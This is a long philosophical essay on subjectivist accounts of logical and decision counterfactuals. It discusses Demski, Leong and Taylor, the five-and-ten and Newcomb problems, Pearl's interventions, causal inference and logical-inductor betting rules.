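Subjectivists no longer ask which counterfactuals are correct, and in place of an answer they have a list of properties that a future theory should have. Critics conclude that the original problem is still there under another name. Their objection combines four charges:

- Subjectivists have changed the question.
- An agent can't learn counterfactuals unless it already has some.
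- Any argument for preferring one kind of counterfactual to another runs in a circle.
- Nothing ensures that an agent with subjective counterfactuals will decide well.

Each of these could be true while the others are false. For example, an agent might learn its counterfactuals easily and still decide badly.

The charge about learning is that an agent must already rely on a counterfactual to value the actions it doesn't take, because it sees only what follows the action it takes. Statisticians have the same trouble with human decisions. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, give the example of judges who decide whether to release people before trial. Only one of the two outcomes happens in each case, so the data usually can't show how a decision compares with its alternative. An agent therefore has to assume that what it saw on other occasions carries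 over to the option it passed up, and critics say this assumption is already a counterfactual. A learning procedure that found good values for untaken actions without any such assumption would refute them.

The charge of circularity is Leong's own point that only someone who already uses counterfactuals can justify them. A theorist could avoid the circle by finding a justification that compares only things that really happen. A theorist could also answer the charge by showing that the circle is as harmless as the one in induction, where people trust past experience because trusting it has worked before.

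The permissive theory lets an agent take the five-dollar bill forever if it believes that the ten would bring it nothing. Theorems about what agents learn are supposed to help, but a reader of *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* objected that any subjective method will be optimal relative to its own starting beliefs, so proving this adds no confidence. Demski replied that this was true only of badly chosen theorems. The charge that the problem has only been moved would fail if someone proved a limit on how much reward such an agent can lose, under conditions that real agents could meet.

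### What subjectivists dropped and what they kept

Subjectivists more or less admit to changing the question by no longer seeking a definition of the correct counterfactuals. MIRI's researchers had wanted that definition, along with a procedure that a limited agent could use to compute the counterfactuals and a reason to expect good decisions from the result.

Demski at first resisted this because he wanted to know what logical causality was supposed to be. He recalls, "I was incredulous that we could get real answers to such questions." His doubt faded, though he had found no answers, once he saw counterfactuals as a more general framework for reasoning, flexible enough to represent what people regard as the right way to think about Troll Bridge. A framework does not have to specify which beliefs are correct. Demski has acknowledged that this settles little, and in an exchange with Leong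 he called his theory of counterfactuals boring and said that it did not directly solve problems.

Demski still demands assurance, though. The learning theorems he hopes for would guarantee that an agent's counterfactuals come to reflect the true consequences of its actions. A critic will object to the word "true". The consequences of taking the ten-dollar bill can be observed if the agent takes it every day, but if it never does, someone has to say what the true consequences would have been, and that is the question subjectivists had set aside. Demski could answer that his theorems need to cover only the actions an agent eventually tries, but then they would give no assurance about the rest.

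Demski also kept the demand for a procedure, but he has not met it. The same reader objected that giving the agent an unrevisable belief that crossing the bridge is worth 10 was no answer, and asked how the counterfactual part of the agent was supposed to think. Demski replied by elaborating on the refundable contracts he had proposed for conditional bets, and admitted that the result sounded like a huge hack.

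In *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* (2020), Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, says she thinks logical counterfactuals are a bad idea, because nobody has given a good account of them and because anyone who reasons about an incoherent world for long enough will reach a contradiction. But the problems that made people want them remain. Her paper therefore suggests a reasonable test of whether it is fair to drop a question in this way, which is whether the person who drops it gives another account of the problems behind it.

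Until recently, Taylor had held counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. On this view, there are only the actions the agent takes and the observations it gets. While the agent deliberates, it does not know what it will do, so several actions are possible from its perspective, and it can compare "if … then" statements about them. These statements are the conditionals of formal logic, so those about the other actions become trivially true once the agent has worked out what it does. They are also trivially true for anyone else with enough computing power to work it out.

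The result is a kind of relativism that makes it hard to judge other agents' decisions. If an engineer has already worked out that a robot will take the five, the robot, which is still undecided, can ask which bill is better. But for the engineer, any statement about what would happen if the robot took the ten is only trivially true, so the engineer can't say that the robot is about to make a mistake. Taylor regarded this as the main problem with nonrealism, and it was one of her reasons for moving to a different theory.

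Demski's subjectivism does better here because it treats counterfactuals as separate beliefs, which a proof about the robot's action does not settle. The engineer can know that the robot takes the five and still believe that taking the ten would have earned it $10. But the robot may believe that taking the ten would have earned it nothing, and under the permissive theory's basic axiom, its belief is as acceptable as hers.

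Changing the question therefore does not by itself refute subjectivism. Soares and Fallenstein, who had asked for the definition, doubted that their question was meaningful, and nobody has to answer a meaningless question. But the engineer's question seems meaningful, so a theory that gives up on the definition must still leave her some way to call the robot's decision bad.

### Changing the subject in logic

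Philosophers of logic have argued about a very similar complaint since 1970, when W. V. Quine claimed that anyone who rejects a law of logic merely changes the subject. He imagined a city where people use "and" to mean "or", and "or" to mean "and". When they say that "A and B" follows from "A", they mean that "A or B" does, so they only seem to have a bizarre new logic.

In *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals*, Kocurek and Jerzak consider how the complaint applies to logical counterfactuals. One of their examples is the claim that the moon would be made of green cheese if the Liar sentence, which says of itself that it is not true, were both true and not true. Most people would call this false. But the claim becomes hard to deny if we specify that "and" and "not" have their classical meanings, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. People who called the original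 claim false seem to have been giving "and" or "not" some other meaning without saying so.

Kocurek and Jerzak accept this diagnosis and build a theory on it. They point out that ordinary counterfactuals can change the meanings of words too. In 2006, astronomers redefined "planet" in a way that excluded Pluto. Someone who then says "if Pluto were a planet, Ceres and Eris would be planets too" is imagining the same solar system classified differently, rather than Pluto in a different orbit.

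In their formal semantics, a sentence is true or false relative to a pair consisting of a possible world and an interpretation, which gives the words their meanings, including "and" and "not". A counterfactual is true if its "then" part holds in all the nearest pairs where its "if" part holds. These pairs may differ from the actual one in the world, the interpretation, or both. A logical counterfactual can therefore be false without impossible worlds, because its "if" part can be true of a possible world when its words have different meanings. But if the interpretation is held fixed, no pair makes the "if" part true, so every logical counterfactual is trivially true, as in the standard account.

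Quine took the change of meaning to show that people who dispute about logic are talking past each other. Kocurek and Jerzak answer that these people are arguing about which meanings to adopt. No convention is the correct one, but people can still argue about which ones better serve a given purpose. A subjectivist could likewise say that the dispute over decision counterfactuals was always about which ones to adopt, and that giving up the word "correct" loses nothing. Leong's position is close to this, although judging counterfactuals by how well they serve their purpose leads into his circle.

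However, I doubt that many agents could use this defence. Another of Kocurek and Jerzak's examples shows why: "If pizza were a vegetable, our children would not be any healthier."

This is true because it is about classification, and calling pizza a vegetable does not make anyone healthier. Likewise, an agent choosing between two bills cares about what it will end up holding, and reinterpreting "returns 10" cannot change that. The agent needs the reading that fixes the meanings and varies the facts, but on that reading Kocurek and Jerzak find only trivial truths. Their semantics yields exactly the same logic as the theory with impossible worlds. It also takes the measure of nearness as given, so, like that theory, it does not specify which candidates are near.

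### Does the comparison with probability hold?

The subjectivists' best defence is that Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti, in the following decade, also declined to say what people should believe, and their theory of probability flourished. They argued that the laws of probability are rules for keeping one's beliefs coherent. They faced the same complaint, since someone can obey all these rules and still be 99% sure that the sun will not rise tomorrow.

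Ramsey agreed that coherence is not the only standard for degrees of belief. He proposed to judge people's habits of belief by how well they match the facts. If someone expects yellow toadstools to be unwholesome, the best degree for that belief is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. De Finetti, who denied that there were any objective probabilities to match, relied on the fact that people who start with different beliefs tend to agree after seeing enough of the same evidence.

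Suppose, for example, that Ann and Ben know a coin lands heads either 80% of the time or 20% of the time. Ann thinks it 90% likely that the coin is biased towards heads, and Ben thinks it 10% likely. Ann therefore gives the next toss a 74% chance of heads, and Ben gives it 26%. They then see eight heads in ten tosses. This result is 4⁶ = 4,096 times as likely if the coin is biased towards heads as it is if the coin is biased towards tails, so both multiply their odds by 4,096. Ann now gives the next toss an 80.0% chance of heads, and Ben gives it 79.9%.

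In 1962, the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a very general theorem of this kind. Let P and Q be two people's probabilities for everything that an endless series of observations might contain. Suppose that Q gives probability zero to every event to which P gives probability zero. Then, with probability 1 according to Q,

sup |P(E | first *n* observations) − Q(E | first *n* observations)| → 0 as *n* grows,

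where E ranges over all events that the observations could settle, and "sup" stands for the largest gap between the two people's probabilities for any of them. If each person's zeros are also the other's, both are certain that their opinions will merge.

The theorem applies only if both people see the same evidence, update on it by the usual rule, and haven't ruled out anything that the other takes seriously. If Ben had been certain that the coin favoured tails, no run of heads would have changed his mind. The theorem also puts no limit on how long agreement will take, and agreement is certain only according to the two people's own probabilities. Two people who rule out the same truths can come to agree on something false. The theorem therefore answers only part of the complaint against Ramsey and de Finetti, but it is a substantial part, because it explains why scientists with different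 starting points so often end up agreeing.

Suppose Ann and Ben watch a robot that takes the five-dollar bill every day. Ann believes that it would get $10 if it took the ten, and Ben believes that it would get nothing. Both expect it to leave with $5 each day, and it does. This observation is equally likely on either view, so it leaves their odds unchanged, even after a thousand days. The theorem applies, but they still disagree about what the robot would get if it took the ten, because they agreed from the start about everything they will ever observe.

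A little experimentation does not necessarily help. Suppose the robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking the ten today. Ann's and Ben's probabilities for any event they could observe today then differ by at most 0.001, so by Blackwell and Dubins's measure their opinions have nearly merged. Yet their expectations conditional on the robot taking the ten differ by $10. If the robot's chance of taking the ten shrinks fast enough, it may never take the ten again, and the $10 gap can last forever while the measured disagreement goes to zero. EDT has this problem too, because the problem affects conditional expectations as well as counterfactuals.

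A subjectivist may reply that probability theory also allows permanent disagreement. Two historians can disagree forever about the contents of a letter that burned before anyone read it. But the letter did have contents, and little depends on what they were. In the robot's case, the dispute is over whether there is any fact about what would have happened if it had taken the ten, and the robot's belief about this is the reason it takes the five. A bet could not settle the question under de Finetti's approach either, because he defined conditional probability through bets that are void when their condition fails, and the robot does not take the ten.

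Unlike the historians, the robot can take the ten tomorrow and find out what happens. The comparison with probability therefore works well for actions that an agent keeps trying. It fails for actions that the agent has given up, where Demski's Dutch book is also weakest.

### Recent attempts at an objective criterion

Critics who find this unsatisfactory want an objective criterion. Leong once tried to provide one in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, where he set out to give the subject a strong philosophical foundation using raw counterfactuals. He later stopped giving raw counterfactuals special authority.

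Physics offers a more straightforward candidate. *Why are counterfactuals elusive?*, an essay from a training programme for AI safety researchers, observes that at least one class of counterfactuals is well defined. Some atoms are replaced with others, and the laws of physics run on from there, even if such a jump could never occur in nature. But a person who wonders how yesterday's picnic would have gone in the rain is changing a mental "weather" variable that does not correspond to any particular set of atoms. If a rain cloud suddenly appeared above the picnic, the guests would be alarmed, which is not what the person had in mind. Similarly, to ask "what if Mr Smith had won the election?", one could change the final count, the votes, or the voters' states of mind, and each change has unwanted side effects. The essay concludes that the hard part is matching human concepts to physical reality.

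For the two bills, this criterion gives a sensible answer. If we rearrange the robot's motors a moment before it acts, it picks up the ten and has $10. In Newcomb's problem, the same procedure leaves the contents of the big box unchanged, so it recommends two-boxing. That answer is objective, but CDT already gave it, and many people looked for logical counterfactuals because they wanted a different one.

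Taylor's replacement for nonrealism, which she calls policy-dependent source code, can give a different answer. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history of observations, and a given program can implement only one policy. Suppose a robot reads its own source code, A, and then takes action X. If it had taken Y at that point, it would have had a different policy and therefore different code, B, so it would not have read A. According to Taylor, the robot goes wrong when it imagines taking Y after reading A. Once it corrects this, it has only consistent worlds to consider. But what the robot sees now then depends on its whole policy, including what it would do later, so the usual order, in which earlier things determine later ones, no longer holds.

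In the discussion below the essay, Demski doubted that these worlds would be the relevant ones. Consider a robot that has played many rounds in which going left always pays 10. A world where its code makes it go right despite that experience might be very unlike ours, and going right might pay 100 there, but that gives the robot no reason to go right in our world. Taylor answered that the alternative was even stranger, because we can easily imagine that a robot that goes right has other goals or isn't a perfect maximizer, but it is very hard to imagine that perfect maximization leads it to go right when left is obviously better.

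Demski then described a series of programs with built-in exceptions. The *N*th goes right if it has played at least *N* rounds and has gone right in at most 1/*N* of them. If a tenth of the worlds containing such programs pay far more than the real world can, then by about the tenth program the robot will probably have come across a world in which going right looks excellent. Each time its share of lefts rises above 90%, going right looks attractive again, so it never learns to go left reliably. Demski admitted that his account of how such a robot might reason was loose.

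A commenter proposed keeping the alternative worlds close to ours by making B exactly like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor accepted this as a version of her idea, but she had called such special cases a "stupid" way to run the counterfactual, which a troll could punish. So even with a ban on impossible worlds, someone has to choose among the possible ones. Taylor did not claim to have a finished theory, but she thought her approach had better prospects than any theory of logical counterfactuals because it did not have to make sense of a contradiction. Demski found the direction more plausible by the end of their exchange but still expected his objection to defeat it.

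## The view that there was no separate problem to abandon

Demski, Leong and Taylor all think decision counterfactuals present a puzzle, but many of their readers disagree. These readers think ordinary prediction, or the causal models statisticians already use, can answer any question worth asking about untaken actions. If they are right, subjectivists had no separate problem to abandon. Several of these readers made their case in 2022, when Leong offered a $1,000 prize for the best essay on his claim that counterfactuals make sense only to someone who already uses them.

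### Counterfactuals as outputs of a world model

On the simplest version of this view, a counterfactual is whatever a model of the world returns for an input that nobody observed. Any agent with limited information needs such a model to make predictions. The calculation is the same whether the input describes something that may happen tomorrow or something that didn't happen yesterday, so an agent that predicts well needs almost nothing more to work out counterfactuals. Suppose our model of Newcomb's predictor implies that everyone who takes only the big box finds $10 in it. Even after learning that Amy took both boxes, we can run the model with the other choice, and it implies that she would have found $10 in the big box if she had taken it alone.

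Impossible suppositions seem to cause no trouble here, because a model leaves out most of the world. If it represents a robot only as something that takes one bill or the other, it contains no source code for the supposition to contradict. One commenter added that even an agent with perfect knowledge could ignore some of what it knows and reason from a simplified model.

A reader of *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* similarly suggested that people consider hypothetical situations in a mental sandbox, separate from their beliefs about the real world. Taylor replied that the sandbox would not help if it contained the robot's code, because running the code would show that it returns one action, contradicting the supposition that it returns the other. She is right, but her objection doesn't apply to a sandbox without the code. The agent then has to decide what to leave out. In his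 own comment on Taylor's essay, Leong mentioned an approach of this kind, which is to erase information until several consistent possibilities remain.

A predictor also has to treat its own actions differently from other data. *Shaking the foundations* describes the errors a sequence model, such as a language model, makes if it doesn't. After writing that cheeseburgers are on the menu, the model treats its own sentence as evidence that they are. The paper also describes a game in which the player tries to choose whichever of two boxes contains a prize. Suppose a model has learned the game from records of players who knew where the prize was, so the chosen box always contained it. The model lacks this information and picks a box at random. It then treats its choice as evidence that the prize is in that box, and assigns probability 1 to winning. If the prize is worth 1 and the other box −1,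 the model predicts a payoff of 1 but receives 0 on average.

The remedy is to stop the model from drawing conclusions about the boxes from its own choice. But in Newcomb's problem, the same remedy leads to two-boxing, because the agent then ignores what its choice indicates about the prediction. A world model can estimate both what to expect on observing an action and what to expect from bringing it about, but EDT and CDT have long disagreed about which estimate an agent should use, and the model doesn't settle that. A defender of EDT might reply that a better predictor would have known it was choosing blindly, so the model's mistake was just a false belief about itself.

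### Newcomb's problem as an ordinary mistake

A commenter on Leong's prize developed this last idea by separating a learning algorithm from what it has learned. On this account, the brain builds a model of the world, and counterfactual reasoning is a set of operations on that model. Everyone has roughly the same machinery for this, which they also use to imagine things, but people reach different conclusions because they have learned different things.

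Suppose someone asks you whether a rainbow-coloured tree has green leaves. Your knowledge of cartoons suggests that the leaves are rainbow-coloured too, but your knowledge of botany suggests that they are green, because most leaves need chlorophyll. Your answer depends on how well each body of knowledge has served you in the past. According to the commenter, people likewise disagree about Newcomb's problem because they have different ideas of free will and of the predictor. When an image classifier mistakes a dog for a cat, people look for the cause in its training rather than conclude that the nature of classification is mysterious. On this view, we should explain a poor choice of boxes in the same way.

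Leong found it hard to believe that the differences were so superficial. CDT's counterfactuals follow an action's consequences forward in time, whereas FDT's also change an earlier prediction. He also wanted to know how an agent *should* reason. Studying the machinery might be a first step, but he would still have to distinguish its good reasoning from its biases.

The commenter accepted that this was a different project and assigned it to decision theory. On this view, the general nature of counterfactuals could not show which ones to use in making decisions. That division is reasonable, but decision theory still has to explain how to make good decisions. The commenter suggested building an intelligent system first and then letting it read essays about Newcomb's problem, as one might with a friend. This may work for a system that can be persuaded to change how it evaluates actions. But Soares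 and Fallenstein's CDT agent would judge the essays' advice by its own counterfactuals, and would keep two-boxing against any predictor that had already copied its code.

### Pearl's interventions

Other readers think that Judea Pearl has already defined counterfactuals. In his theory, structural equations state how each variable gets its value from others. An intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as one of several recent analyses of counterfactuals, so philosophers don't regard the matter as closed.)

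A LessWrong member called Darmani, who had worked on a programming language for counterfactuals, wrote *What is a Counterfactual* for Leong's prize. It introduces Pearl's theory with a game in which you guess the roll of a die and win if you are within 1 of the true number. If *G* is the guess and *D* is the roll, the equation for the result is

win = 1 if |*G* − *D*| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise.

In the causal graph, arrows run from *G* and *D* to the result, and there is no arrow between *G* and *D*. Suppose you guess 1 and learn only that you have lost. Pearl's method for finding out whether you would have won with a guess of 4 has three steps:

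1. Use what happened to learn about what you didn't see. A guess of 1 loses only if the roll is 3, 4, 5 or 6, so each of these now has probability 1/4.
2. Set *G* to 4, ignoring whatever made you guess 1.
3. Recompute the result. A guess of 4 wins on a 3, 4 or 5, so you would have won with probability 3/4.

Before the roll, a guess of 4 had only a 1/2 chance of winning. The counterfactual chance is higher because it takes account of your loss. The calculation involves no contradiction and does not require a measure of how near one possible world is to another.

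Pearl's method also solves the five-and-ten problem. In the payoff equation, each bill is worth its face value. Setting the action to "ten" therefore gives a payoff of 10, even given a proof that the robot will take the five, because the intervention removes the equation that produced the five.

But the method needs a graph to work on, and the observed facts may fit more than one. John Wentworth, in *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?*, discusses a resistor of 1,000 ohms that carries a current of 1 milliamp with 1 volt across it. If it is connected to a supply that holds the voltage fixed, an engineer will say that the voltage causes the current:

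*V* = 1 volt, *I* = *V* / *R*.

If the supply holds the current fixed instead, the engineer will say that the current causes the voltage:

*I* = 1 milliamp, *V* = *I* × *R*.

Every measurement of the existing circuit is the same in both cases. But if someone puts in a 2,000-ohm resistor, the current falls to half a milliamp in the first circuit, while the voltage rises to 2 volts in the second. A graph of the resistor alone can't show which will happen, so the graph has to include the supply.

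Wentworth argued that these counterfactuals were facts about the physical world, because an engineer can swap the resistor and see what happens. A commenter objected that unless someone actually swaps it, the word "can" makes this an explanation of one counterfactual by another. Wentworth agreed, and concluded that counterfactuals belong to our models rather than to the world. He didn't think this made them very subjective, since a model has to match the world to be useful for almost any purpose. That requirement strongly constrains beliefs about resistors, which engineers swap all the time, but it is a much weaker constraint on an agent's beliefs about an action it never takes.

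Even the right arrows sometimes don't settle a counterfactual. Suppose a language model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" to either of two prompts, and has just answered "yes" to the first. Would it have answered "yes" to the second? The chance is 50% if we imagine a fresh random choice, but 100% if we imagine the same random draw having the same effect. Both answers fit the model's probabilities. Beckers reports in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) that two research groups chose a rule that favours counterfactual outputs close to the actual one, and that both defended it as useful in practice. Beckers objects that this is the wrong rule for explaining a model's answers, because an explanation needs a small change in the prompt that makes a large difference to the output. So specialists are choosing counterfactuals to suit a purpose, much as Leong said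 people do.

Someone who only has to make a decision may not need counterfactuals of this kind. In a letter on Pearl's blog, Patrik Hoyer of the University of Helsinki argued that a decision requires only

P(future | *do*(action), *see*(context)),

the probability of each outcome if one carries out the action, given what one can observe now. Shminux, a commenter on Wentworth's essay, similarly advised people to stop asking about the unchangeable past and ask what the system will do in a similar set-up. *Why are counterfactuals elusive?* gives a modest reason to keep thinking about the past, which is that imagining yesterday's picnic in the rain may help someone plan the next one.

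Hoyer is right that a decision concerns the future. But his formula still contains a counterfactual in the sense that matters to decision theory, because it gives a probability for every action, including those the agent won't carry out. Looking ahead also doesn't help a robot that has already worked out what its code will do, because its other actions are impossible even when they lie in the future.

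One commenter on Taylor's essay, who works on AI safety, was untroubled by having to choose a graph and described Pearl's approach as editing a list of facts. To ask whether the floor would have stayed dry if a vase had not broken, one first deletes the fact that the vase broke and any facts that imply it. Several edits are usually possible, and they can lead to different probabilities. Goodman had found this choice of what to hold fixed a serious difficulty in 1947, but the commenter regarded it as design freedom and thought the method good enough for safety work. A subjectivist could say almost the same. Demski would add only that some of the designs are irrational and that a theory should identify them.

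### Rejecting Newcomb's problem as a test

Leong thought Pearl's approach was insufficient because it belongs to CDT, which recommends two-boxing. But whether Pearl's approach recommends two-boxing depends on how one draws the graph. An agent two-boxes if it intervenes only on its action, and one-boxes if it intervenes on the function that the predictor also computes, as in FDT. Both graphs are consistent with a predictor that was right 99 times out of 100, and one can calculate an answer from either using Pearl's rules.

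Another commenter on the prize avoided this choice by rejecting Newcomb's problem as a test of decision theories. The commenter thought that most people on LessWrong had also rejected it, but that those who still believed in the test wrote most of the posts about it. The commenter also doubted that anyone who rejected the test could write an entry that Leong would accept. Leong replied that people could assess the arguments for and against circularity whatever they thought of Newcomb's problem.

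The five-and-ten problem involves no predictor, only an agent that knows its own code, so it remains even if we reject puzzles that depend on a predictor. It is reasonable to distrust those puzzles because nobody has encountered such a predictor. But predictors are less far-fetched for programs than for people, since anyone with a copy of a program can run it in advance to see what it will do.

People who reject the test are in effect asking for good decisions only in cases where nobody's prediction depends on how the agent decides. Pearl's method gives good decisions in those cases if someone supplies the right graph. FDT's defenders lack such a graph for logical facts, and a robot on its own would have to learn even the ordinary causal graph.

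### A mistake in the original question

Taylor takes the puzzle more seriously but thinks it comes from a mistake about what the robot could have done. In her example, a robot learns that its source code is A, takes action X, and later runs A and finds that it returns X. The robot remembers feeling that it could have taken Y. To keep believing this, it seems to need a possible world in which A returns Y, but no such world is coherent.

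Under counterfactual nonrealism, the robot's feeling reflected only its ignorance at the time. Before it has worked out that it will take the five, it can usefully reason that taking the ten would leave it with $10. Taylor worried that this reasoning is unavailable to anyone who already knows the robot's choice. One reader didn't think the resulting relativism was serious, arguing that whoever knows more is closer to the truth. But in this case extra knowledge is a handicap, because it leaves an engineer with only trivial conditionals for judging the robot.

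Nonrealism also fails to ensure good decisions because, as Taylor acknowledged, it leaves the agent open to the five-and-ten problem. Demski suggested replacing the conditionals of formal logic with conditional probabilities, and treating these as basic rather than defining them by the usual ratio of probabilities. He believed such an agent could avoid the problem, but nobody had built the theory he was describing.

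Policy-dependent source code has an answer to the five-and-ten problem. Suppose the robot has read its program, A, and proved that A takes the five. On Taylor's view, a robot that took the ten would be running another program, B. The proof is about A, so it implies nothing about what B would earn, and the robot can still compare the two bills.

The difference between A and B extends into the past. If the robot runs B, its programmers must have written B, and something must have led them to do so. Taylor accepted that this chain would end in a difference in the universe's initial conditions, its laws, its random events, or the robot's place in it. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* describes the same difficulty for human choices in a deterministic world. If you had chosen differently, it seems that no law of nature would have been broken and that the universe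 would have begun the same way. In 2023 Gallow published a theory meant to preserve both intuitions, but the essay expresses doubt that this can be done. Taylor was willing to give up the intuition that the universe would have begun the same way.

A reader pointed out that Taylor's approach also does not determine which program B is. B might be a program that prefers larger bills, or a damaged copy of A that is about to break down, and the robot's prospects would be quite different in each case. Taylor agreed that the alternative was underdetermined and that this was a theoretical problem, but she thought that it often made no difference and that one could sometimes consider a whole family of programs. She also expected her approach to have much in common with EDT, since in both an agent's choice is evidence of what sort of agent it is.

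Taylor has therefore removed the contradiction from the robot's question without saying how the robot should find the answer. She assigned that task to the robot's world model, which would state what observations to expect from each policy, and remarked that learning a good one is a problem for every approach. (One reader replied that an early form of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning, had essentially solved it.)

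### Can an account do without the notion?

Leong's general reply to people who offered him a system in place of counterfactuals was to ask them to show why the parts that looked counterfactual were not. They seemed to think that a system no longer depended on counterfactuals if they could describe it without using the word. Even a rule like "given this string of symbols, do that" covers strings that may never arrive.

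Demski made a more precise version of this point against Taylor. He proposed that a counterfactual is "real" if it can be true or false whether or not its "if" part holds. Suppose an agent has seen a coin land heads, and we want to know whether it would have paid if the coin had landed tails. The formal conditional "if tails, it pays" is automatically true, and the conditional probability of paying given tails is undefined. But if we describe the agent as a function from observations to actions, its value for "tails" can be "pay" or "refuse" even though the coin landed heads. Anyone who describes an agent as a function has therefore already accepted some real counterfactuals.

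Taylor was happy to accept these, because what a program returns for an input it never receives is an ordinary logical fact. She had only wanted to avoid supposing that a program returns something it does not. This reply is sound, but it also shows why a predictor doesn't get decision counterfactuals automatically. A robot's world model takes the robot's action as an input, which one can vary without contradiction, but in the world that action is the output of the robot's code. The model can treat the action as an input only because someone has separated the robot from its surroundings, which is the complaint Demski and Garrabrant made about the programmer who swaps in new code.

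Leong's prize went to *Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”*, which argues that people invented counterfactuals but not causality, and that evolution favours agents whose reasoning follows real causes. Leong accepted that a machine could manipulate the right symbols without having any concept of a counterfactual. A robot with a good world model would not need philosophy to take the ten-dollar bill. But to choose that model over another, its designer has to ask how the robot would have done with the other one.

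## Whether experience can teach what untaken actions would do

Medical researchers face the designer's question whenever they test a drug. The Rubin causal model, a standard framework in the health and social sciences, gives each patient two potential outcomes, one with the drug and one without. The data always lack one of these outcomes, as they do in the case of the judges who decide on release before trial. If Carol takes the drug and recovers in four days, researchers cannot observe whether she would have needed seven without it.

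Researchers use other patients to estimate the outcome they can't observe. They toss a coin for each member of a large group to decide who gets the drug. If the treated patients recover in 4 days on average and the others in 6, the researchers conclude that the drug shortens recovery by about 2 days. They assume that the coin tosses had nothing to do with how ill anyone was, and that one patient's treatment did not affect another's recovery. Anyone who later relies on the result also assumes that new patients will resemble those in the study.

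The Rubin model also assumes that Carol's missing outcome exists, so that either she would have recovered within a week without the drug, or she would have failed to. Philosophers call the underlying principle conditional excluded middle. *The Logic of Counterfactuals and the Epistemology of Causal Inference* (Lin 2024) drops this principle but keeps the model's successes by combining the model with causal graphs. If this works, people can learn which drugs help without supposing that there is a fact about how each patient would have done on the other treatment. In that case, critics of subjectivism can't claim that learning requires a complete set of true counterfactuals, though they can still claim that it requires assumptions linking the cases where someone took an action to the cases where nobody did.

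An agent that learns from its own decisions is in a worse position than researchers running a randomized drug trial. The agent normally picks actions for reasons rather than at random, and in Newcomb's problem the contents of the big box are tied to how it picks.

### Betting on both actions

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski tests what such an agent could learn. The agent repeatedly plays Newcomb's problem against a perfect predictor, with $1 in the small box and either $10 or nothing in the big one. Its beliefs are the prices in a logical inductor's market. Each hypothesis is a trader, and a trader's wealth measures how much the agent relies on it, so a hypothesis that keeps losing money should lose its influence.

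Let *p* be the market's probability that the agent will one-box this round. According to the physical hypothesis, the big box's content would be the same whichever action the agent took. According to the logical hypothesis, the content would match the action. They value the two actions as follows:

- physical hypothesis: one-boxing 10*p*, two-boxing 1 + 10*p*
- logical hypothesis: one-boxing 10, two-boxing 1

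If the market gives two-boxing probability 1, then *p* = 0 and two-boxing is worth $1 under both hypotheses. If it gives one-boxing probability 1, one-boxing is worth $10 under both. The hypotheses differ only about the action the agent won't take, so an agent with a settled habit can't learn which one is right.

At *p* = 0.5, the physical hypothesis values one-boxing at $5 and two-boxing at $6, while the logical hypothesis still values them at $10 and $1. The hypotheses now disagree about both actions, and the logical hypothesis will be exactly right about whichever action the agent takes. The trader who bets on the physical hypothesis therefore seems bound to go broke.

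Suppose this trader has most of the money, so the market opens at its prices. The logical trader buys a share in the payoff of one-boxing for $5 because it expects the share to be worth $10. It also sells a share in the payoff of two-boxing for $6, expecting that share to be worth $1. The agent then one-boxes and receives $10, so the one-boxing share rises to $10 and the logical trader gains $5.

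But nobody will ever observe what two-boxing would have paid in that round. If the market keeps bets on it open, the share is worth whatever other traders will pay for it. The big box turned out to be full, so the physical trader's hypothesis implies that two-boxing would have paid $11. The price moves to $11 and can stay there forever. The logical trader sold at $6 a share that now costs $11, and this $5 loss cancels the $5 it gained on the other share.

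The market could instead refund every bet on an action the agent didn't take. The logical trader would then keep its $5 gain. The following table shows its results for both choices.

| Logical trader's bets at *p* = 0.5 | Agent one-boxes | Agent two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing share, bought at $5 | now $10: gains $5 | if open, now $0: loses $5 |
| Two-boxing share, sold at $6 | if open, now $11: loses $5 | now $1: gains $5 |
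| Total if bets stay open | $0 | $0 |
| Total with refunds | +$5 | +$5 |

The totals would also be zero for other values of *p*. The physical trader prices two-boxing exactly $1 above one-boxing both before and after the agent acts, so buying one share and selling the other gains or loses nothing. A trader could bet on just one of the two actions, but both prices depend only on *p*, so this would be a bet on what the agent will do, which the market already forecasts well. Demski wondered whether the logical hypothesis must lose money or might break even. With equal stakes at these prices, it breaks even despite being right every time.

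With refunds, it earns 10(1 − *p*) when the agent one-boxes and 10*p* when the agent two-boxes, which averages 20*p*(1 − *p*) a round. That is $5 at *p* = 0.5, but only about 20 cents at *p* = 0.01 and nothing at *p* = 0. So refunds let the agent learn, as long as it stays unsure what it will do.

### Who chooses the settlement rule

An agent can learn different things under the two rules even when the boxes, choices, payments and starting beliefs are identical. A designer has to pick one rule before the first round. No later result can show that rule was correct, because the rule determines which hypothesis a result supports.

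The choice between keeping the bets open and refunding them illustrates the critics' charge well. Keeping them open treats "what two-boxing would have paid today" as a real question and lets the richest trader answer it. Refunding them treats an action's value as what it pays on the rounds when the agent takes it, which is close to the definition of a conditional expectation. A designer who prefers refunds has therefore leaned towards EDT before the agent makes any choice.

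Demski prefers refunds because he thinks an agent should be able to learn which of two bills is better by trying both, and he calls it a pathology when a dominant hypothesis prevents this. Eisenstat once defended the agent that never learns, which one-boxes only to gain information. Such an agent can consistently believe that the predictor fills the box when the agent is exploring and leaves it empty when the agent one-boxes for the money, since every full box it has seen fits this belief.

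Demski asked whether an agent with refunded bets would go wrong if it met a predictor like that, and left the question open. It probably would at first, because it would take the full boxes as evidence that one-boxing pays, start one-boxing for the money, and find the box empty. The empty box would then be evidence of its mistake, whereas the agent with open bets, facing the ordinary predictor, can stay wrong without ever seeing such evidence. This is a point in favour of refunds, at least for agents that can recover from the mistake.

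### An unproved result

A commenter on Demski's essay doubted that the physical hypothesis would survive even with open bets. Its trader holds shares in two-boxing that no observation will settle, and if it had to sell them, the logical trader would offer only about $1. When two traders disagree permanently, any price between the most one will pay and the least the other will accept could count as the market price. If the price of the untaken action stayed the same, the logical trader would keep its gains on the other action and gradually win.

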